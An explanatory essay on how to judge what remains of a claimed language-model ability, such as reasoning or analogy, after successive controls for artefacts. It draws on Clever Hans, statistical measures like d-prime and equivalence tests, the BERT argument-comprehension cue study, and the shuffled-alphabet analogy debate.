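# When each new control shrinks a claimed language model ability: how to judge what remains

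## What controls remove and what they leave

Language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Researchers test them for abilities such as reasoning, drawing analogies or working out what another person believes. A high score rarely settles whether a model has the ability, because the model can reach right answers by methods that have little to do with it. Critics therefore repeat the test with controls that block those methods one at a time. Often the score falls with each control but stays above chance, and people disagree about how strongly the remaining above-chance performance supports the claimed ability.

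In an invented example, a model scores 90% on a test of deductive reasoning. Each question gives a few premises and two conclusions, only one of which follows, so random guessing would score about 50%. One critic points out that the questions and answers have been online for years and writes new questions of the same kind, and the score drops to 75%. A second critic notices that the valid conclusion in the new questions tends to be the longer one, and evens out the lengths. The score drops to 66%. A third critic worries that the model simply picks whichever conclusion is true in everyday life, and replaces words like "dog" and "baker" with made-up ones. The score drops to 63%.

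The statement under test is a *capability claim*, meaning a claim that a named model can do a named kind of thing, under stated conditions and to a stated degree. "This model can pick the valid conclusion out of two, for short arguments, well above chance" qualifies, but "This model can reason" is too vague. Each of the critics' three changes is a *control*, meaning a change to an experiment, or a comparison condition, that removes or measures one rival explanation of the result. The rival explanations here are *artefacts*, sources of success other than the claimed ability: a remembered question, a telltale length and everyday plausibility. The *baseline* is the score a system without the ability would get, here 50%. The *residue* is what remains of the original effect after a given set of controls, measured against the right baseline. In this case the model started 40 points above the baseline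 and ended with a residue of 13 points, though the subtraction is not always so simple.

In philosophy, an error theorist about some area of talk holds that none of its sentences is true, as Daly and Liggins explain in *In Defence of Error Theory*. An error theorist about arithmetic, for example, thinks that "2+2=4" is untrue because it requires numbers to exist and there are none. Applied to a machine, *error theory* has a narrower meaning, an account of why a system appears to have a property that it lacks. A critic who attributes the 90% to memory, length and plausibility, and denies that the model has any grasp of what follows from what, has an error theory of the score. So far it is only a *partial error theory*, because it covers 27 of the 40 points and the critic still has to explain the other 13.

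### Three readings of the same scores

Nothing in the sequence 90, 75, 66, 63 settles what those 13 points are.

The remaining points may reflect a modest but real ability to tell which conclusion follows, with the earlier controls having removed only artefacts that inflated the score. If so, the next control should change very little, provided that it could have removed an artefact and does not make the questions harder in some other way. A residue that keeps about the same size through several such controls is a *stable residue*. Shrinking drops (15 points, then 9, then 3) are not enough to show that one is coming, because their size depends partly on which artefacts the critics happened to think of first.

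They may instead come from an artefact that nobody has controlled for. For example, the valid conclusion may more often repeat a word from the last premise. In that case, controlling for the repetition would lower the score to about 50%. But a control aimed at the wrong artefact would leave the score at 63%, just as a real ability would. An unchanged score therefore supports the ability only to the extent that there was reason to think the control might lower it.

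Alternatively, the controls may have hidden part of the ability itself, in which case 63% understates what the model can do. Made-up words remove everyday plausibility, but they also require the model to keep track of unfamiliar terms. This is an *auxiliary demand*, something a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, describe an example from animal psychology. A researcher put a treat in a container, moved the container behind a screen, left the treat there and then showed the dog the empty container. Dogs did badly, and early studies concluded that they could not keep track of hidden objects. Later work found that the container was distracting them, and several independent measures now suggest that dogs do have the ability.

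If the controls have made the task harder in this way, another harsh control may well lower the score further, and the drop would look just like the discovery of another artefact. A more informative experiment would keep the artefacts out but remove the extra demand, for example by using familiar words in conclusions that are neither likely nor unlikely in everyday life. The score should then rise if the extra demand had been lowering it.

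The three readings can all be true at once. The 63% might reflect a real ability, with the nonsense words lowering the score and a leftover cue raising it. A sceptic can always name one more possible artefact, and a proponent one more possible demand, so either side can keep changing the standard of evidence if nobody has agreed in advance what would count.

### Clever Hans

Sometimes controls leave nothing at all. The best-known example is a horse.

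In 1904 a former mathematics teacher in Berlin, Mr von Osten, was showing visitors a horse called Hans that tapped out answers with its right forefoot. He had taught Hans for four years using wooden pins and a counting frame, and rewarded correct answers with bread and carrots. Hans appeared to do arithmetic, read, spell, give the day of the week for a date and identify musical notes. In September a commission of thirteen people, including a circus manager, the director of the zoo and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, watched closely for signals that would reveal a trick and found none. Hans also answered other people correctly when von Osten was away. The first control, against deliberate signalling by von Osten, had therefore removed none of the horse's apparent ability. Many people concluded that Hans could think, although the commission had not said so.

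Stumpf then began proper experiments with two colleagues, one of them Pfungst, whose *Clever Hans* (1911; first published in German in 1907) gives the full account. They mainly varied whether the questioner knew the answer. They held up a card with a number on it, sometimes so that only the horse could see it. Hans tapped the correct number in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it, and in 8% of 49 when nobody did. For addition, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number in the horse's ear, so that only Hans had both. He got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the experimenters repeated the sums with the answer known. They alternated the two kinds of trial, so a tired or sulky horse could not account for the gap. Because a horse can tap any number, guessing would be right far less than 50% of the time, and Pfungst put the few successes down to chance.

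Hans seemed to retain some ability in one series, where he correctly gave the weekday for four of fourteen dates even though the questioner did not know the answers. But the horse's keeper was standing nearby and happened to know those four, which were all close to the day of the experiment. When the experimenters asked about more distant dates, Hans stopped answering correctly.

Hans evidently needed something from a person who knew the answer. To find out which sense was involved, Pfungst fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans was right on 2 of 35 trials when he could not see the questioner, and on 89% of 56 trials when he could, with the blinders still on. His success in the second case shows that the blinders had not damaged his ability merely by upsetting him. In an earlier attempt with smaller blinders, Hans kept straining to see round them, and on 39 trials nobody could be sure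 whether he had seen the questioner. He answered correctly on 72% of those trials. Von Osten combined them with the trials on which Hans certainly saw nothing, which made the horse seem to be right more than half the time without seeing the questioner. A newspaper reported that Hans could still answer in blinders, but this remaining success came from blinders that did not reliably block his view.

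Pfungst then found the cue. After asking a question, people bent forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the number they expected, their heads jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. They didn't know they were doing this. In the laboratory, Pfungst played the horse's part, tapping by hand while 25 people, one at a time, thought of numbers. Of these, 23 made the same movements, which were rarely as large as a millimetre.

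Once Pfungst knew the cue, he could get any answer from the horse. Asked to tap 13, Hans went on to 20 if Pfungst stayed bent until then. Asked for 3 plus 4, Hans tapped 14 if Pfungst raised his head at 14. Hans didn't respond to any question if Pfungst stood upright throughout.

The questioner's movements also explained Hans's mistakes. His answers were one too high or one too low when the questioner's head jerked slightly late or slightly early. His apparent fondness for the number 3 came largely from questioners whose concentration lapsed after a couple of taps. During the experiments, Pfungst's success rate in getting Hans to tap 7 rose from 53% to 96%, while von Osten, who had years of practice, did not improve. It is hard to see why the success rate would have depended on the questioner's practice if Hans had been counting.

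The occasions when Hans was right and the questioner wrong did more for the horse's reputation than anything else, but Pfungst could find records of only seven. In one, a count who believed it was the seventh of the month asked for the date, and Hans correctly tapped 8. Pfungst judged that four of the seven were certainly or very probably lapses of concentration that happened to land on the right number, and that the records of the other three were too thin to explain. Those three hardly count as a residue, because a residue is an effect measured under controls, and Hans's success disappeared under controls.

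This case sets a demanding standard for explaining away a claimed ability completely. Performance fell to chance when the cue was removed and recovered when it was restored. The cue also worked when there was no problem to solve, and it explained the errors as well as the successes. For the invented model, the equivalent would be a feature of the wording whose removal lowered the score from 63% to 50%, and which led the model to choose a wrong conclusion whenever a critic added the feature to that conclusion.

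Even so, the experiments refuted a claim about only one horse. Stumpf took the failure of such patient teaching as support for the view that hoofed animals cannot think in concepts at all. Pfungst generalised more cautiously, which looks wise. *Trained Quantity Abilities in Horses (Equus caballus)* describes a later experiment in which Uller and Lewis had horses choose between two containers after watching apples go into each. The horses chose the larger number for one against two and two against three, but not for four against six. Another team did not find the same ability. The claim that horses have some sense of small quantities is a separate one and needs its own tests.

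The rule that psychologists took from the affair is that a person who knows the answer should not both put the question and score the response. They do not always keep it. Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, complains of studies that still have no proper control for cueing, and cites an experiment in which handlers of sniffer dogs reported more alerts at places where they wrongly believed there was a scent to find. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, describe the same effect in the attempts of the 1970s to teach apes sign language: when Herbert Terrace went back over the videos of the chimpanzee Nim, it turned out that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. (They give Hans's cue as an exhalation, but Pfungst tested breathing and found that it made no difference.)

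### Why language models attract so many rival explanations

Hans got nearly all his cues from one source, which a good pair of blinders could block, but a language model has far more to draw on. As Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, such a model is a neural network, a large web of simple units whose connections carry numerical weights. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the network is good at predicting the next *token* (a word or a piece of a word) in text from websites, books and articles, often trillions of words of it. Further training, on sample conversations and on answers that people have ranked, turns the network into a chatbot. The training text may well include the questions a researcher later uses as a test, or close variants of them. It also contains many small regularities that happen to go with right answers, and a model that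 relies on one of these can do well until somebody rephrases the question.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, compare the situation to a student doing well on one tutor's arithmetic tests and no better than chance on everybody else's. The tutor starts to wonder whether the student cheated or the tests reused the same questions. Memory is only one possible explanation. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes a model that seemed to work out what the characters in a story knew, but had a rigid bias towards answering that they did not know. Researchers discovered the bias when they added stories implying that the character did know, and the model's answers did not change.

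The same features can hide an ability. Because a model takes in tokens instead of single characters, it may receive a long number in awkward chunks, and Voudouris and colleagues report that models do much better at sums with large numbers when researchers reduce this problem. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude more generally that failure on one version of a task counts against an ability only if no equally good explanation of the failure is consistent with the model having the ability. The training method doesn't settle the question in advance either. Millière and Buckner point out that models memorise some passages word for word but also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data, and that learning by prediction does not limit a system to prediction.

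With a small model, researchers can choose the training text. Millière and Buckner cite models that were trained only on sentences with the subject next to the verb, yet still made the two agree when many words separated them. This control comes close to ruling out the possibility that the models copied the answer from similar training examples. Critics who test someone else's finished model can seldom do this, so they have to write new questions or reword existing ones, and each change rules out only one or two of the ways a model could reach the right answer.

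## Recording the claim and what each control takes away

A dispute about one ability can involve several research groups, model versions and scoring methods, and people soon lose track of what changed between tests. A ledger records these changes, with the capability claim at the top and a line below it for each control.

The entry for the claim should name the model and version, the task, the conditions, the degree of success and the result that would count against the claim. For a test of deductive reasoning, it might read: "The March 2026 version of model M, given no worked examples and no tools, picks the valid conclusion out of two at least 60% of the time on arguments with up to four premises. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. A success rate reliably below 60% on new questions would count against this claim." Researchers should write the last sentence before they run any controls,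 while nobody knows whether the results will support the claim.

The line for each control gives the change made, the artefact it targets, the scores before and after, the baseline and a 95% interval. The interval shows how far the score could be off because the test used these questions and not others.

The ledger also needs the scoring rule, because changing the rule alone can move a score as much as a control does. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, trained one small model on English text and another on a Spanish translation of it, so both were trained on the same facts. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions in school science. The usual method counts the option the model gives the highest probability as its answer. Scored this way, the English model got 71.6% and led the Spanish one by 5.3 points. Dividing by the length of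 each option in tokens cut the English score to 65.7% and widened the lead to 8 points. The lead disappeared when the models had to write their own answers, and it shrank to less than a point when the researchers paraphrased every option and counted only the most probable wording of each. If somebody changes the rule partway through a dispute, readers can easily mistake the change in score for the effect of a control.

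### Allowing for guesses and biases

A score of 62% is 12 points above chance on a test with two options per question. With four options, chance is 25%, so the same score is 37 points above it.

Chance is sometimes too low a baseline. *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans* (Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues, 2024) tested how well combinations of short word sequences from the questions predict the right answers in modern multiple-choice benchmarks, and found evidence that language models might be using such patterns. If a program that looks only at word patterns scores 57% on a two-option test, those patterns could account for all but 5 points of a model's 62%. Deleting the part of the question that the ability needs gives another such baseline. *Pre-training Is (Almost) All You Need* (2020) describes this check on COPA, a test in which a model reads about an event and picks its more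 plausible cause or effect. With the event deleted, the language model RoBERTa-large still chose correctly 54.6% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

Subtracting the higher baseline can underestimate the ability, though. A word pattern may point to the right answer on a question that the model solves by reasoning, and the subtraction then discounts that correct answer. Removing the pattern from the questions, if possible, is better because it returns the baseline to 50%.

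A model's bias towards one answer can also distort its score on a yes-or-no test. Suppose a model has to judge whether each of 100 arguments is valid, and 50 of them are. The *hit rate* is the share of valid arguments that the model calls valid, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of invalid arguments that it calls valid. Model M calls 40 of the valid arguments and 10 of the invalid ones valid, so its hit rate is 0.8 and its false-alarm rate is 0.2. Model N calls 48 of the valid arguments and 35 of the invalid ones valid, so its rates are 0.96 and 0.7. If the test contained only valid arguments, N would score higher than M.

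Psychologists who study perception combine the two rates in a measure called *d-prime*, written d′:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84. Model M therefore has a d′ of 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68. Model N has a d′ of 1.75 − 0.52 = 1.23, so it is worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones despite its higher hit rate.

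A model that always says "valid" has a perfect hit rate, but its false-alarm rate is also 1, so d′ is zero. Strictly, z(1) is infinite, so researchers commonly add 0.5 to the number of "yes" answers and 1 to the number of trials when calculating each rate. Both rates are then 50.5/51, and d′ is still zero. The model in the last section that always answered that a character did not know something would also score zero.

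If the model gives a confidence and not just a yes or no, the natural measure is *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that the model is more confident that a randomly chosen valid argument is valid than that a randomly chosen invalid one is, with a tie counting as half. For example, a model might give confidences of 90, 60 and 40 to three valid arguments and 70, 30 and 20 to three invalid ones, which makes nine possible pairs. The 90 is higher than all three invalid scores, and the 60 and the 40 are each higher than two, so AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Perfect discrimination gives 1. A model that says "valid, 95% sure" every time ties on every pair and scores 0.5, the same as chance.

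### Why controls have to run together

Suppose model M scores 90% on a two-option reasoning test, and two critics each apply a different control. One writes new questions, in case the model remembers the old ones, and M scores 72%. The other keeps the old questions but makes the two conclusions equally long, and M scores 70%. These results don't show what M would score under both controls together, because the drops of 18 and 20 points may overlap. Adding the drops assumes that they don't, and gives a score of 52%. That would leave only 2 of the original 40 points above chance, which most people would count as no ability.

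Then somebody runs both controls at once, on new questions with conclusions of equal length, and the model scores 62%.

| Test | Artefact targeted | Score | Above chance (50%) | 95% interval, 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | none | 90% | 40 points | 83% to 94% |
| A: new questions | memory | 72% | 22 points | 63% to 80% |
| B: equal lengths | length of the valid conclusion | 70% | 20 points | 60% to 78% |
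| A and B together | both | 62% | 12 points | 52% to 71% |

The sum is wrong because the controls overlap. Perhaps the critic who wrote the new questions for control A also happened to write conclusions of more even length. Memory might then have been worth 8 points and length 20, with control A removing the 8 and half of the 20, and control B removing all 20. Adding the two losses counts 10 of the length points twice. The four scores do not prove this account, because they would be the same if, on some questions, the model needed both a partly remembered answer and a telltale length to choose correctly. Either control alone would then prevent it from succeeding on those questions, and the sum would again count them twice.

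Overlap also makes it misleading to attribute a fixed number of points to a single artefact. In the table, new questions lower the model's score by 18 points if they come first and by 8 if they come after equal lengths. The separate drops in the earlier sequence of 90, 75, 66 and 63 also depend on the order of the controls, although their total of 27 points does not.

The sum can also be wrong in the other direction. If a model can find the answer from either memory or length alone, each control by itself barely lowers the score. The score might fall from 90% to 88% with new questions, and from 90% to 88% with equal lengths. Adding the two drops predicts 86% with both controls, but the joint test might give 50%. A proponent who had seen only the separate tests would have reported a residue of 36 points that does not exist.

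Two controls give four combinations, which are easy to test in full, but five give 32. A shorter plan is to test the model with no controls, with all five, and with each one left out in turn. These seven tests show what each control adds to the other four.

### How much a score can prove

A model that gets 62 questions out of 100 right might have got 56 or 67 on another hundred of the same kind. The 95% interval for its underlying success rate runs from roughly 52% to 71%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate about 95 times in 100. So the residue in the worked example could be as large as 21 points, or hardly more than the 2 that the faulty addition predicted. The result neither confirms nor refutes the claim at the top of the ledger, a success rate of at least 60%. Four times as many questions would halve the width of the interval, so 62% on 400 questions would give roughly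 57% to 67%.

Differences between scores are even less certain. The 10-point overlap in the table comes from four separate scores, each with its own error. With 100 different questions in each test, its interval runs from about −7 to 27. Estimating the overlap to within 5 points either way would take about 1,100 questions per test. Researchers can often get a narrower interval by giving the model two versions of the same question and comparing the results pair by pair. These intervals don't account for other sources of variation, such as the wording of the instructions, so they are, if anything, too narrow.

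A small test is weak evidence that a control has removed an ability entirely. If a third control brings the score down to 57 out of 100, the interval runs from 47% to 66%. Because that includes the chance level of 50%, the result is "not statistically significant", and a critic may report that the ability has vanished. But the same data are consistent with a true score of 66%, which is 16 points above chance. Almost any ability will produce a non-significant result if the test has few enough questions, so the result may only mean that the test was small.

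An *equivalence test* requires the critic to show that the residue is negligible. Before looking at the data, the critic chooses a margin, the smallest residue that would matter, such as 5 points. The test then checks two hypotheses, that the true rate is at least 5 points above chance and that it is at least 5 points below. The critic may call the residue negligible only if the test rejects both. If chance is 50%, a score of 57 out of 100 fails, while 1,010 out of 2,000 passes comfortably.

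One can also turn the procedure round and ask for the smallest margin that the data would support. For a score at or above chance, this is

ceiling = (score − chance) + 1.645 × standard error

where the standard error measures the luck of the draw (about 5 points for 100 questions at these scores and 1.1 points for 2,000) and 1.645 sets the error rate of each one-sided test at 5%. For 57 out of 100 the ceiling is about 15 points, and for 1,010 out of 2,000 it is about 2.3. "Any residue is probably below 2.3 points" tells the reader far more than "no significant effect", and it lets a proponent who cares about smaller effects say so.

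In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) used this method after finding that none of eight open models could reliably report changes made to their own internal activity. Two of the models supplied 11,216 pairs of trials, each pair having one trial with a change and one without. With so much data, the ordinary test led to the opposite mistake, counting a useless effect as significant. The models' AUROC was only about 0.5007, but the interval for their discrimination excluded chance. The equivalence test put the advantage below 0.15 percentage points.

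Even that ceiling depends on the scoring rule. Ferrara had dropped every pair that contained an unreadable answer. Counting unreadable answers as non-detections instead moved d′ from 0.004 to −0.12, a drop about thirty times the size of the original estimate. A statistical ceiling accounts for sampling error under one scoring rule, so a careful ledger also records the results under the other reasonable rules.

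### A ledger that ends at zero

In a 2019 case, controls left nothing of a claimed ability. Ivan Habernal and colleagues had introduced the test involved in *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) to measure whether computers can follow everyday arguments. Each item has a claim, a reason for it and two candidates for the *warrant*, the unstated assumption that connects the reason to the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google. The wrong one is that they all do, which would make the same reason support the opposite claim.

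The task looked hard. *SemEval-2018 Task 12* (2018) describes 21 systems from a competition that used the task's 1,970 items. Many hardly improved on guessing, and the best scored 71.2%.

*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) tested BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Niven and Kao trained the larger version of BERT further on the task's 1,210 training items, repeating this 20 times from different random starting points. The best run scored 77%, only three points below the average for people without training in the task. The median run scored 71%. Niven and Kao were suspicious because answering the Google item requires knowing a good deal about monopolies and search engines, and nobody had supplied BERT with that knowledge for the task.

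Niven and Kao first looked for words that predicted the right answer. In 64% of the items, the word "not" appeared in only one of the two warrants, and that warrant was the right one 61% of the time. Choosing the warrant with "not", and guessing on the remaining items, would score about 57% on the whole dataset. But on the test set the "not" rule was right only 52% of the time, so this word alone cannot explain the 77% score. They also found many weaker cues, including "is", "do", "are" and "cannot".

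Niven and Kao trained BERT on the warrants alone to measure all the cues at once. The best run scored 71%, even though there is no argument to comprehend without a claim or a reason. Adding the reasons raised the best score by 4 points, and adding the claims raised it by 2. They added these gains to the 71%, got 77%, and concluded that cues accounted for all of BERT's performance.

That sum has the same weakness as the one in the worked example, since two gains measured separately may overlap. It also relies on the best of many runs. The median runs scored 67.5% with the warrants alone, 57.4% with the reasons added and 50.3% with the claims added, so the extra material brought no gain. The experiment does show that BERT could have earned most of its score without following an argument, but not whether it did so when it saw the whole item.

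The next control came much closer to settling that. Niven and Kao added a mirrored copy of every item, with the claim negated and the right answer switched. For example, when the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the right warrant is that all other search engines redirect to Google. Each warrant is now right once and wrong once, so any rule that uses only the warrants gets exactly half the answers right. They trained BERT on the original items and tested it on the mirrored set. The best run got 53% and the median run 50.5%.

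| Test of BERT (chance 50%) | What it checks | Median run | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original items | the claimed ability | 71.2% | 77.0% |
| Warrants alone | how far cues in the warrants can go | 67.5% | 71.2% |
| Mirrored set | success with those cues cancelled | 50.5% | 53.3% |

If the negated claims had only confused the model, so that it kept its 77% on the original items and guessed on the copies, it would have scored about 64% on the two together. To fall to 50%, it must either have lost its success on the originals as well or have kept choosing the same warrants after the claims changed, as a model that ignored the claims would.

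Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had "learned nothing about argument comprehension". That seems about right for BERT trained on these items, although training it on mirrored items as well raised its score above chance. They attributed this to combinations of words across claims and warrants, which mirroring the warrants does not cancel, and left the details for a later paper. Habernal and colleagues had already tried adding mirrored items to the training set, and their simpler models had ended up guessing. They took the failure as a sign of how hard the task was. After Niven and Kao's experiments, it looks more like an early sign that the models had been relying on cues.

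The zero residue applies to one model under one kind of training, so later models need their own records. *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) used the mirrored set without training any model on the task, so no model could pick up cues from the training items. The study joined the reason, each warrant and the claim, and counted the version to which the model assigned the higher probability as its answer. BERT-large scored 51.7%, and RoBERTa-large, a similar model trained on much more text, scored 59.9%. RoBERTa-large therefore has a residue of about 10 points above chance after the control that had reduced BERT to chance, though this residue may include the word combinations that Niven and Kao suspected.

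Recent models do far better on the original items. In *ArgBench*, Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026) tested several open models on them and scored the answers by macro F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and is close to accuracy when there are two equally common answers. Llama-3.3-70b scored 0.865 with no examples and 0.908 with four, and Qwen3-32b scored 0.850 and 0.876. Trained people get about 91% right. BERT had needed more than a thousand labelled items to learn which words to favour, so a model shown four or none has had little chance to learn the same trick. But the dataset had been public for years when these models appeared, so they may have seen the answers in training. The first lines to fill in for these models would be the mirrored set and a set of newly written items, separately and together.

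The entry for conditions would also need care. When Ajjour and colleagues prompted the models to think step by step, Llama's score on the same items fell to 0.549 and Qwen's to 0.673. Llama sometimes did not follow the required answer format, and Qwen reached its length limit before answering on 78% of the benchmark's reasoning questions. The researchers filled in a random answer wherever they could not find one.

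## Checking whether a control removed an artefact or the ability itself

When a critic rewrites the questions and a model's score falls, the new questions may also be harder for a reason unrelated to any trick the model used. Yet people are much quicker to conclude from such a fall that the earlier success was a trick than they would be with Llama, where nobody would take a lower score under step-by-step prompting as proof that its earlier success on the warrant items was a trick.

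If the control removed an artefact, a system that has the ability should do about as well on the new questions as on the old ones, and the model's new mistakes should look like those that relying on the artefact would produce. If the control added a difficulty, adding that difficulty to the old questions should make the model do just as badly on them, and removing it from the new questions should make the model recover.

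### The robustness strategy

Grzankowski and colleagues call the usual argument from a lower score to a missing ability the *robustness strategy*. It has three steps:

1. If a model has an ability, it should succeed reliably on every type of task for which that ability is enough.
2. The model fails on some task of that type.
3. We should therefore be less confident that the model has the ability, because the ability is no longer the best explanation of its successes elsewhere.

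The argument is strongest when the change would be trivial for anyone with the ability. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) took familiar tasks and changed one of the usual assumptions, for example by asking for sums in base 9, where 8 + 1 makes 10. A model with a general procedure for addition should do about as well as before, while one whose procedure works only in base 10 should do worse. GPT-4 and the other models they tested did worse on the altered tasks but mostly stayed above chance. Memory of ordinary sums explains both the success in base 10 and the drop in base 9, whereas a general grasp of addition doesn't explain the drop. The scores above chance suggest that the models also had some general procedure.

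The more often a model with the ability would fail the altered task, the less a failure should lower our confidence that the ability exists. Suppose a critic thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack an ability, and that a model without it would fail the altered task 80% of the time. If a model with the ability would fail only 20% of the time, a failure should lower the critic's confidence from 50% to 20%. If the altered task is so awkward that even a model with the ability would fail 60% of the time, a failure should lower it only to about 43%.

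One of the objections Grzankowski and colleagues raise to the way people use the strategy comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between *competence*, what a system is able to represent and infer, and *performance*, what it does on a given occasion. Language models are notorious for miscounting the letter r in "strawberry", but they may receive the word as the three tokens "str", "aw" and "berry". If so, the failure has more to do with how the model receives the word than with how it reasons. Millière and Buckner cite a more striking case, in which researchers found evidence that language models form a general circuit for syllogisms (arguments like "all men are mortal, Socrates is a man, so Socrates is mortal"). The researchers also found evidence that knowledge of the world stored elsewhere in the model can override this circuit when the two conflict. Such a model gives wrong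 answers in those cases but still has the ability in a fairly literal sense.

Another objection is that people fail in odd places too. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know it was Noah. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to how models handle a riddle about a surgeon who cannot operate on a boy because "that boy is my son". Models have learned the answer, that the surgeon is his mother, and often repeat it even when someone rewrites the riddle so that the mother is dead. People also accept invalid arguments more readily when they believe the conclusion, and Millière and Buckner report that language models do the same. These parallels suggest that a model can have an ability despite a few predictable lapses. They are a much weaker defence of a model that fails across a whole class of problems that people find easy, and Grzankowski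 and colleagues accept that a sufficiently catastrophic pattern of errors would be strong evidence against an ability.

They also ask where contamination ends and learning begins. If a story about a mistaken belief appears in the training text, the same story with new names is hardly a new test. But nobody can say exactly how different a question must be, and people who do well on tests have usually practised on similar ones. A critic who counts every resemblance to the training text as contamination has ruled out learning altogether. (How finely to define the ability itself is a further problem, since a narrow definition makes it easier to fail.)

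### Added demands and bad controls

The first step of the robustness strategy applies only to tasks that a model can do with the claimed ability alone. If the altered task also requires another skill, such as counting, a model could fail despite having the ability, so failure is weak evidence that the ability is missing.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, measured the effect of such demands by testing the same models with more and less demanding methods. Having a model produce an answer, for instance, is more demanding than comparing the probabilities it gives to answers supplied by the researcher. Models scored lower with the more demanding methods on analogies, reflective reasoning, word prediction and judgements of grammar. The gap was widest for small models and those with less training data. A demanding test can therefore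 make it look as if only the large model has an ability, when both have it but only the large one can also meet the test's other demands.

Statisticians call a related mistake a *bad control*, meaning an adjustment that removes part of the effect the researcher wants to measure. *Mostly Harmless Econometrics* (Angrist and Pischke, 2009) gives the example of estimating how much a degree raises earnings by comparing only people in the same type of job. Suppose that office jobs pay $45,000 and manual jobs $25,000, whoever does them, and that a degree raises the chance of getting an office job from 25% to 75%. Graduates then earn $40,000 on average and non-graduates $30,000. But within each type of job the two groups earn the same, so the researcher would conclude that a degree has no effect on earnings. The comparison misses the effect because it holds the job fixed, and a degree raises pay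 by changing which job people get.

A critic might forbid a language model to write out intermediate steps, in case it is copying a familiar derivation. But if the model reasons by writing out steps, the ban removes the reasoning along with the copying.

Whether a control is bad depends on what counts as part of the ability. Suppose a researcher compares models on analogies between strings of letters and adjusts the scores for how well each model can find the next letter in an alphabet. The adjustment is sensible if finding the next letter is only an auxiliary demand, but if it is part of solving the analogy, the adjustment removes part of what the test was meant to measure.

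### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

If "abcd" changes to "abce", what does "ijkl" change to? Most people say "ijkm". The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed such puzzles in the 1980s to study analogy with problems that require little background knowledge. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2023), in *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, gave them to OpenAI's GPT-3 and to 57 undergraduates. GPT-3 beat the students' average on most types of problem. Webb and colleagues concluded that it could reason by analogy on problems it hadn't been trained on.

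Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that problems of this kind were already on the web. They made up a shuffled alphabet beginning x, y, l, k, w, b, printed it above each problem and widened the steps to two letters, so that "xylk" changes to "xylb". GPT-3 got fewer than 10% right on four of the six problem types. It held up only on removing a repeated letter and sorting, which never require a new letter. The 121 students Hodel and West tested did about as well on the altered problems as on the ordinary ones, although Webb had expected people to find the altered problems much harder too.

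Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, altered the alphabet by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, or by replacing the letters with symbols. Over all the alphabets, including the ordinary one, people got 75.3% right, GPT-3 48.8% and GPT-4 45.2%. People's scores stayed roughly level as the alphabets grew stranger, while the models' fell. Lewis and Mitchell also checked whether the models could read the alphabets by asking for the letter just before or after a given one. GPT-4 was right at least 93% of the time in every alphabet.

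In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) attributed the errors to an auxiliary demand, counting. They argued that the solver has to count to find each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and that language models count badly. GPT-4 got 21.7% of problems in Hodel and West's alphabet right. A version that could write and run code used it to look up the positions, and did about as well as people. The same version scored 22.5% when told not to run code, so the improvement came from running code. Letting GPT-4 write out its reasoning without code helped, but less. On a separate test, GPT-4 correctly stated how far apart two letters were only 10.8% of the time.

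Their 2024 preprint, which has slightly different figures, breaks down GPT-4's results with code by problem type. GPT-4 solved 70 of 120 problems, or 58%, with a 95% interval of about 49% to 67%. It got 19 of 20 right when the last letter had to move forward. It got none of 20 right when a sequence contained a letter out of place, although 16 of those answers followed another rule that also fitted the example. When it had to extend a sequence with a two-letter step, it failed nine times out of ten because it assumed a step of one and didn't run code to check. Hodel and West's problems were online before GPT-4's training data ended, so it might have seen them. The preprint therefore also reports results in a new shuffled alphabet, where GPT-4 with code did almost as well.

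These experiments show that GPT-4 had trouble with positions, but the code changed two things at once. Replacing letters with their positions removed the need to count, and it also turned a strange alphabet into the whole numbers in order, a far more familiar sequence. Webb and colleagues reply that people also solve new problems by recasting them as familiar ones, and that GPT-4 wrote the code without being told to. That is a fair defence of GPT-4 with code as a solver of analogies, but it does not settle whether GPT-4 without code failed because it could not count or because the alphabet was unfamiliar. A cleaner test would print the neighbours above each problem ("after x comes y, after y comes l"), which removes most of the counting but keeps the alphabet unfamiliar.

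Lewis and Mitchell (2024) deny in a later paper, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, that the problems require counting at all. They argue that the solver only has to know what comes after what, and that the puzzles' creators did not intend them to involve arithmetic. This seems right for one-letter steps, since GPT-4 could nearly always name the next letter. It is less convincing for two-letter steps, where the solver has to notice that the last letter has skipped over another letter.

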